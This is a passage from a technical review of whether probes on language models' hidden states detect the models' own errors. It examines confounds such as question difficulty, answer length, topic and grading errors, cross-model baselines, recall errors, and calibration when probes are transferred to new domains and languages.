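| Length | Long answers contain more errors | Measure AUROC among answers of similar length |
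| Grading errors | The grader marks some kinds of right answer wrong | Regrade with an independent method |

### Probes fitted to random labels

A probe can also score well by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabelled the text to match, and fitted the same kind of probe to the new labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only learn them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

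$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason why researchers prefer them.

The method works because the same words occur in both the training and test sets, whereas questions usually occur in only one. If researchers give each question a random label, nothing the probe memorizes will help on new questions, so its AUROC will be about 0.5 and selectivity will just be the real AUROC minus 0.5. A useful control has to assign the random labels by something that appears in both sets, such as the topic.

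*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure what a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

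High selectivity does not rule out the other explanations in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property. That inference goes too far when the property is correctness, because a probe that detects only difficulty will easily beat a control trained on random labels, which have no relation to difficulty. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that was selective in other tests still learned random part-of-speech labels with 74% accuracy.

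### Baselines that see only the question's text

Seo and colleagues measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B Instruct will answer correctly. They turned each question into a vector with sBERT, a text encoder that, at 22.7 million parameters, is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the vectors. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

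They then removed two shortcuts, topic and answer type. They split the questions so that no subject appeared in both training and test data, and they removed two-option questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. The table compares the text-only classifier with a small neural network fitted to Llama's hidden states.

| Question set | AUROC, text only | AUROC, hidden states | Difference |
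|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.127 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.105 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, both controls | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The differences come from the AUROC scores. The paper's own subtraction for HotpotQA uses 0.684, which is the text-only score for another question set.)

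On ParaRel, most of the probe's apparent success came from detecting the question's topic, because Llama answered nearly everything correctly in some subjects and nearly nothing in others. In every row, the hidden states still contain information that the small encoder misses. Seo and colleagues attribute this remainder to self-awareness, but it is only an upper limit on self-awareness, because a larger model would also recognize which people are famous and which facts are obscure without having to assess itself.

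Dates, like topics, can confound a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns against mixing easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe could then predict correctness by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure questions about older events, which the model often gets wrong, and check whether the probe still works on the older questions alone.

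### Length and grading errors

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. Predicting hallucination from length alone would give an AUROC of 0.79 on those two fifths. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length by itself often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors.

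*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested whether its detector was relying on response length by dividing responses into four length bands and measuring AUROC in each. The scores were between 0.955 and 0.980, so length cannot explain much of the detector's success. Among the longest tenth of responses, AUROC was 0.865, but with a margin of ±0.08.

Grading errors are harder to notice because they look like model errors. Seo and colleagues cite a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field whose answer key lists only physics. A model that names another of his fields gets no credit, and a probe can learn which subjects have incomplete keys. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the grader and the confidence score share a bias, grading errors shift AUROC consistently in one direction rather than just adding noise. For example, if a grader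 tends to mark long answers wrong, any confidence score that falls as answers get longer will look better than it is.

### A difficulty-only predictor

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A predictor that sees only the difficulty level gives every easy question 90% and every hard question 30%. There are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs:

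| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 6,300 | Right answer ranked higher |
| Easy | Easy | 900 | Tie |
| Hard | Hard | 2,100 | Tie |
| Hard | Easy | 300 | Wrong answer ranked higher |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6{,}300 + \tfrac12\cdot 3{,}000}{9{,}600} \approx 0.81$$

The predictor is also perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5 within the easy questions and within the hard ones, because it gives every question in a group the same score.

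Suppose a better predictor also ranks 70% of the pairs within each level correctly. Its overall AUROC is $(6{,}300 + 0.7\cdot 3{,}000)/9{,}600 \approx 0.88$. It has information about individual answers, which the difficulty-only predictor lacks, but its overall AUROC is only 0.06 higher.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula for several attempts at each problem:

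$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. Studies that collect one answer per problem have $\lambda = 0$, so even a high AUROC cannot show that a probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

Bulut then measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. For each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he predicted correctness from the model's success in its other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the solution, although most problems had only one other attempt.

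He also reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicts success from the first four tokens of a reasoning model's response. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). A probe trained on differences within problems did slightly better, with 0.556 at token 32. In a separate analysis of individual problems, only three of the 22 had strong early signals, and failures were rare in those three.

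These tests cover the first few hundred tokens, before most of the reasoning, so they do not show that probes at the answer itself would fail. Bulut predicts, however, that the high scores Zhang and colleagues reported for intermediate answers would shrink substantially under the same controls.

A question's general difficulty can also differ from its difficulty for a particular model. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on a problem reflects DeepSeek-R1's knowledge. A probe that recovers this rate detects what Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) head to predict, and many people would call that self-knowledge. Separating it from general difficulty requires a second model, because comparing attempts by one model at the same problem cannot distinguish the two.

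### Predicting one model's errors from another

Suppose researchers fit a probe to Mistral's hidden states to predict Llama's errors. Those states contain only what Mistral has computed from the text using its own knowledge. If this probe does as well as one fitted to Llama's hidden states, the simplest explanation is that both probes use information the two models share, such as which questions are hard. The Llama probe's success is then no evidence that Llama has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own errors that other models lack.

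Kapoor and colleagues ran this kind of test with their trained estimators. Mistral 7B predicted the errors of Llama 2 7B better than Llama 2 7B did. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings performed about as well as the probes on the models' frozen hidden states. However, the estimators saw the proposed answer as well as the question. Mistral may have done better because it encodes more of the answers, which would let its estimator check the proposed answer without judging how difficult the question was.

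Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, removed this advantage by hiding the answers. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether it would answer correctly, and 77.6% of its predictions were right. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do as well as either model. These figures therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that models have little self-knowledge.

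Their later experiment is more informative about outside predictors. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It then predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, without using Llama's hidden states.

#### Questions on which the models disagree

An outside model can also do well even if models have self-knowledge. If each model has a private signal of its own success, and two models usually succeed on the same questions, each one's signal will also predict the other's success. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

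One experiment fitted probes to the hidden states at the end of each question, then compared a model's own probe with the best probe on another model. On complete sets of factual questions, the difference in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.021. The experiment then tested the same probes, without refitting them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own probe did better in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034 on average over the layers and by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. There was no consistent advantage on mathematics.

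The test favours a model's own probe. If the outside probe relies partly on signs that the outside model will succeed, those signs predict the wrong outcome on every question where the models disagree. Such signs would themselves be model-specific information, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. But the near-zero difference on the complete sets better indicates how much a model's own hidden states add in practice.

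Much of the rest may come from familiar names and subjects. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, had the model process only those, and trained a probe to predict success on the original question. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on factual questions and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they did no better than chance.

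This complicates the comparison of base and aligned models. A probe's AUROC could stay the same through post-training even if the smaller model-specific part of the signal had disappeared, because general difficulty is as easy to read as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how much the model's own probe outperforms an outside model's probe, both before and after post-training.

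#### Question-only probes

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) argue that a probe on the question does find something specific to the model. Using hidden states from the end of TriviaQA questions, they subtracted the average for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. A new question's score is its position along the resulting direction. They compared six models' scores with the predictions of a classifier trained on OpenAI's text embeddings of the same questions.

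On TriviaQA, the text classifier scored higher than the direction for five of the six models, with an average AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.78. But on questions about which country a city is in, the direction scored higher for all six models, with an average of 0.84 compared with 0.68, and neither method had been trained on such questions. Neither worked well on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that hidden states contain a signal of the model's competence that the question's text does not.

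The baselines were text embeddings and the models' stated confidence. They did not include another language model's hidden states, so the probe may be picking up how famous a person is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The highest-scoring mistakes also included famous people, such as A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years.

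### Errors produced by recall

A probe that relies on familiarity should fail when a model makes a mistake about something it knows well. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In their example, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago and may use that association to answer correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. When asked about a person it doesn't know, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city.

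They separated the two kinds of error as follows:

1. They asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, and graded the answers.
2. They blocked attention from the later tokens to the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. They took the average change for right answers as a threshold.
4. They classed a wrong answer as a recall error (an "associated hallucination" in the paper) if its change was above the threshold, and as an error without recall if it was below.

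Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 recall errors and 7,381 errors without recall. In both right answers and recall errors, information flowed strongly from the name to the end of the prompt, and the two groups' hidden states there overlapped. Errors without recall formed a separate cluster.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different methods separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

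| Method | Recall errors | Errors without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row controls for fame using page views. These involve no model, but they detect errors without recall nearly as well as the best probe does. Among the least-viewed people, 5% of answers were right and 94% were errors without recall. Among the most-viewed, 52% were right, but 14% were recall errors, which page views cannot detect.

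Fine-tuning the model to decline gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 errors without recall and 1,000 right answers, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced errors without recall. It declined 28% of those that had produced recall errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly.

#### How strong the evidence is

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Part of the resemblance between recall errors and right answers follows from how they chose the errors. They counted an error as recall only if it depended on the name more than the average right answer does. Blocking the name also tends to change a confident prediction more than a vague one, so the selection probably favours confident errors. This may be why the answer's probability fell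 to chance at telling these errors from right answers. However, they found the same resemblance when they corrupted hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, a test they had not used to classify the errors.

An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance (its 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.72). The probe at the end of the prompt used only last-layer activations from before the model wrote its answer. Orgad and colleagues got better results with probes on the answer's tokens, and Tan and colleagues' probes detected consistent errors fairly well. Recall errors are therefore hard to detect from the model's activations, but probably not impossible.

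#### What this implies for post-training

Both models in the detection tests are base models, so the tests don't directly measure the effects of post-training. But they suggest another way a probe's score could fall without any of the signal being erased. Recall errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes. With an AUROC of 0.69 for recall errors and 0.93 for the other kind, the combined score would be about 0.89. If post-training raised the share of recall errors to 50%, the combined score would drop to 0.81, even if each kind of error remained as detectable as before. A researcher who compared only the combined scores might wrongly conclude that post-training had erased part of the signal.

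A probe's failure on the added errors would also not show that post-training had distorted or erased information. The base model's hidden states barely distinguish such errors from right answers either, so there may have been little information to begin with.

It is unclear whether post-training adds recall errors. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were much more common in aligned models, and most recurred on resampling, as recall errors might. But post-training could also make a model more confident in errors that don't involve recall, and a probe should still detect those. Blocking attention to the name in matched base and aligned models would show which is happening.

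### The value of a difficulty signal

For many purposes it does not matter why a probe works. In the worked example, a user who checked only the answers to the 100 hard questions would find 70 of the 80 errors. Bulut also accepts that difficulty signals are useful for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. These signals do not help choose among several answers to the same question, and they miss mistakes on easy questions. If a probe detects only difficulty, an outside model might also be able to estimate difficulty without access to the hidden states.

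Seo and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both found probes that beat text-only baselines. But the baseline has to see the same text as the probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe that read the first 48 tokens of two answers to the same question picked the right one 71% of the time, while a simple classifier based on the words in those tokens did so 76% of the time. On another set of questions, the probe did better than the text classifiers, but its advantage was not clear on the pairs held out for the final test.

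## Tests on questions unlike the probe's training data

Researchers train a probe on one kind of question and apply it unchanged to another to test whether a language model has a general internal representation of how reliable its answers are. If it does, a probe that learned to read that representation from trivia questions should also work on medicine or arithmetic. A probe that learned only which trivia topics are difficult, or which names are familiar, should do much worse.

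A probe's failure on unfamiliar questions does not prove that the information is missing, because a new probe fitted to those questions might still find it. The same is true when a probe fitted to a base model fails on the aligned version.

### Truth probes and negation

The best-known early failure was in predicting whether statements are true, rather than in predicting a model's own errors. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an existing probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden state near its end. They trained it on hidden states from LLaMA 30B, a base model, using statements on subjects such as cities and inventions. On scientific facts, which were left out of the training data, the probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated some of these facts, changing "The earth orbits the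 sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because negation would have made each of its correct answers wrong. The real probes scored between 18% and chance, so they probably responded in part to the claim without its negation. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

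Later work attributed much of the failure to the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics, base version | Successful topics, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
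| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The criterion is easy to meet, but the pattern suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Post-training never reduced the count, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that truth directions persist afterward.

Bao and colleagues also applied their probes to answers that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had given to TriviaQA questions. One probe classified 80% of the answers as true, although only 55% were right. The paper's figures imply that it classified 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones as true. The probe therefore separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its scores were too high.

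Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether transfer failures come from the probe or from the hidden states. They altered statements with typos, translation or unusual word order, and fitted new probes to the altered text. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes' AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as the wording became less probable to the model. On MMLU it fell even for questions the model had answered correctly. Some transfer failures therefore happen because the hidden states separate true from false less well. The performance of the model's P(True) fell faster than that of the probes.

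### Shortcuts in a model's own answers

Probes for a model's own errors can also learn features that merely correlate with correctness, such as answer length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove these shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training a probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone could predict the label.

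They trained small neural networks on TriviaQA in this way and compared them with ordinary correctness probes on two other question sets. These are the AUROC scores:

| Post-trained model | HaluEval, ordinary probe | HaluEval, balanced labels | PopQA, ordinary probe | PopQA, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
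| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probe did better for Gemma and Llama, as expected if it relied on shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Balancing the labels doesn't remove shortcuts as completely as the paper says. Suppose short answers are right 70% of the time and long ones 30%. A probe could score "True" as correct after short answers and "False" as correct after long ones, and it would be right 70% of the time using length alone. A linear probe can't combine length and label this way unless the language model has already combined them, but a neural network can. This may partly explain why the neural networks beat the linear probes in five of the six transfer tests.

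Other recent results are mixed. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), probes trained on two question sets did not transfer robustly to a third, which differed in answer format and type of error. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained in one domain fail in others. On two unfamiliar news sources, however, the forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues remained better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

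### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested what a trained confidence score tracks as questions become less familiar. They trained ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic.

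They put each topic entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The medical test questions, for instance, were about ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the arithmetic ones were all multiplication by a single digit. They also chose the topics so that the models were about equally accurate on both sets.

They computed two quantities from the probabilities $p_j$ that a model gave to the $M$ options. Accuracy on a question was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

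$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\ln p_j$$

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy ($r = 0.04$). After training, a linear readout from the last layer reached a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out topics. The experiment changed both the training and the way confidence was measured, so some of the gain may come from using a readout instead of stated confidence.

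The average hides a difference between subjects. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Readout | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | Middle layer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | Middle layer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Single-digit multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic problems, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with the rest of medicine. When they tested the models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, confidence also followed consistency more closely than it followed accuracy. Across all test questions, confidence was closer to consistency the farther a question was from the most similar training questions ($r = 0.49$).

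The models' confidence began to track their consistency early in training. On science and medicine, it later came to track their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics, so the models were mostly learning how often they answered particular questions correctly. Yax and colleagues compare this to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer.

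The last layer feeds directly into the output, so a readout there could simply pick up the answer probabilities. They therefore also trained models with a readout at the middle layer. Confidence still followed consistency, but its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared.

#### Confidently repeated errors

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its entropy is about 0.17 and its consistency about 0.88. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong, but consistency is the same in both cases, so a confidence score that depends only on consistency must be the same too. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was much too high on many of the medical questions for which the model reliably chose a wrong option.

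This may also explain why the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, which were trained to predict something close to consistency, transferred better than correctness probes.

The medical correlations don't prove that confidence reflects consistency alone. If it did, and the relations were linear, accuracy and consistency would have a correlation of about $0.81/0.94 \approx 0.86$. A lower correlation would mean that the confidence score also contains some separate information about correctness. The probes of Tan and colleagues detected errors made with high consistency fairly well, even on a different question set, so Yax and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the inside. However, those probes had access to the answer, while the models here had to predict their accuracy before answering.

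The training updated the models' weights, so the experiment does not show what their hidden states contained beforehand. The models were fairly small, with weights compressed to 4 bits, and they answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Two of the base models appear alongside their post-trained versions, but the main results average over all ten models, so they do not isolate the effect of post-training. If post-training makes wrong answers more consistent, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest, a confidence score that rises with consistency will also rise on those errors.

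### How a change in accuracy spoils calibration

Raising every confidence by the same amount changes neither AUROC nor a correlation, so a probe can rank answers to new questions as well as before and still give badly wrong probabilities. A change in the model's accuracy between the two sets of questions can be enough to cause this.

Suppose a pattern in the hidden states appears with 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. The model gets 500 of 1,000 trivia questions right, so the pattern appears with 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A probe trained on trivia learns to give 80% confidence when the pattern is present and 20% when it is absent.

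The model then gets only 200 of 1,000 medical questions right. The pattern appears with 160 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so 80% confidence is far too high. The pattern is absent from the other 40 right answers and 640 wrong ones.

| | Trivia | Medicine | Medicine, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the pattern | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence without it | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
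| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On the medical questions, the uncorrected probe's Brier score is no better than that of always predicting 20%, although it ranks answers as well as before. If $\pi$ is the model's accuracy on the training questions and $\pi'$ its accuracy on the new ones, the correction is

$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(p) + \text{logit}(\pi') - \text{logit}(\pi)$$

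This correction requires only the new accuracy, which a researcher can estimate from a modest number of graded answers. No such correction would help if the pattern had stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Real hidden states may also reflect the greater difficulty of the new questions. If they do, the probe gives lower scores without any correction, as Xi and colleagues' probe did when they applied it to harder questions.

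### From French to other languages

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's French answers and applied it to five other languages without any further training. The probe reads a weighted average of all the layers at the last token of the answer. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions, asked without answer options:

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained on that language | ECE, French probe | ECE, probe trained on that language |
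|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 27% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| English | 40% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Polish | 23% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 22% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 22% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The French probe kept most of its ability to rank answers in every language, but its calibration collapsed in Russian. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally worsened with linguistic distance, and they attribute the loss of calibration mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages.

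That explanation doesn't fit the Russian result. The model was only five points less accurate in Russian than in French, which could account for an error of about 0.05. If the probe was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.42 means it gave Russian answers an average confidence of about 64%. English had the largest difference in accuracy but a much smaller error. More likely, hidden states for Russian text are shifted along the probe's direction, which would raise all the scores together and leave their ranking largely intact.

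The opposite happened with Japanese on another set of questions, when the probe read the hidden state before the answer. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on Japanese, but both had an ECE of 0.11. The model was right 12% of the time, so low scores were enough to keep the calibration error small.

These results show that some of the signal is common to different languages, but they do not show that it is missing from the model's outputs. The average token probability of the answer, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the Russian MMLU questions and 0.74 on the Japanese ones, slightly better than the French probe.

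### From easy questions to hard ones

Hager and colleagues, who trained probes on a copy of a model damaged with dropout, also tested whether probes trained on easy questions work on harder ones. They assumed that developers might have only questions that a model nearly always answers correctly, so they trained on 1,000 easy questions about science and common sense. They then used the dropout probes, and ordinary probes trained on the undamaged model, to judge the original model's answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA, a set of 198 very difficult science questions.

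| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, dropout probe | ECE, ordinary probe | ECE, dropout probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 25% | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 0.179 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55% | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.399 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32% | 0.486 | 0.529 | 0.610 | 0.533 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68% | 0.683 | 0.655 | 0.261 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 53% | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.406 | 0.274 |

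More than 90% of the answers in the ordinary probes' training data were right, and the probes still predicted high accuracy on the hard questions. They ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on MMLU-Pro but less reliably on GPQA, where the small number of questions gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.09.

Dropout reduced calibration error in every row of the table but lowered AUROC in four of the five. Across all 12 combinations of model, question set and token position, it improved the Brier score in 11 and lowered AUROC in 6. Hager and colleagues therefore compare the method to a calibration correction that needs no difficult questions.

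Much of the improvement probably comes from lowering the expected base rate. The dropout probes beat a constant forecast of the model's accuracy on Brier score in only 2 of the 12 combinations, although that forecast requires knowing the accuracy on hard questions. The dropout probes also became underconfident on an easy test. For Llama, which answered 93% of those questions correctly, ECE rose from 0.054 with the ordinary probe to 0.199 with the dropout probe.

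### From one benchmark to another

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used a probe to change a model's choice among options. For each option $j$ of a multiple-choice question, a small neural network reads the hidden states and predicts the error in the model's probability $p_j$:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL centres the predicted errors so that they sum to zero, adds them to the original probabilities, and rescales the result. This can change which option has the highest probability.

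Miao and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading comprehension, then applied it unchanged to four other benchmarks. Across three post-trained models with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 14% in relative terms and ECE fell by 49% on average.

Accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points on the science benchmarks ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, but by only 1 to 4 points on mathematics. Calibration could improve even when accuracy barely did. On mathematics, Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.202 to 0.032, while its accuracy rose by less than one point. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are.

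The multiple-choice format protects CORAL from part of the base-rate problem. Each question has exactly one correct option, so with four options per question, 25% of the options are correct however difficult the questions are. A probe that judges open answers lacks this protection, because the share of correct answers can change with difficulty.

The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the corrected confidence separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The gains on the science benchmarks are still evidence that something besides question difficulty transferred, since knowing how hard a question is cannot help choose among its options. The network may have used differences in how right and wrong options are worded. This could be tested by training a classifier on only the text of the options.
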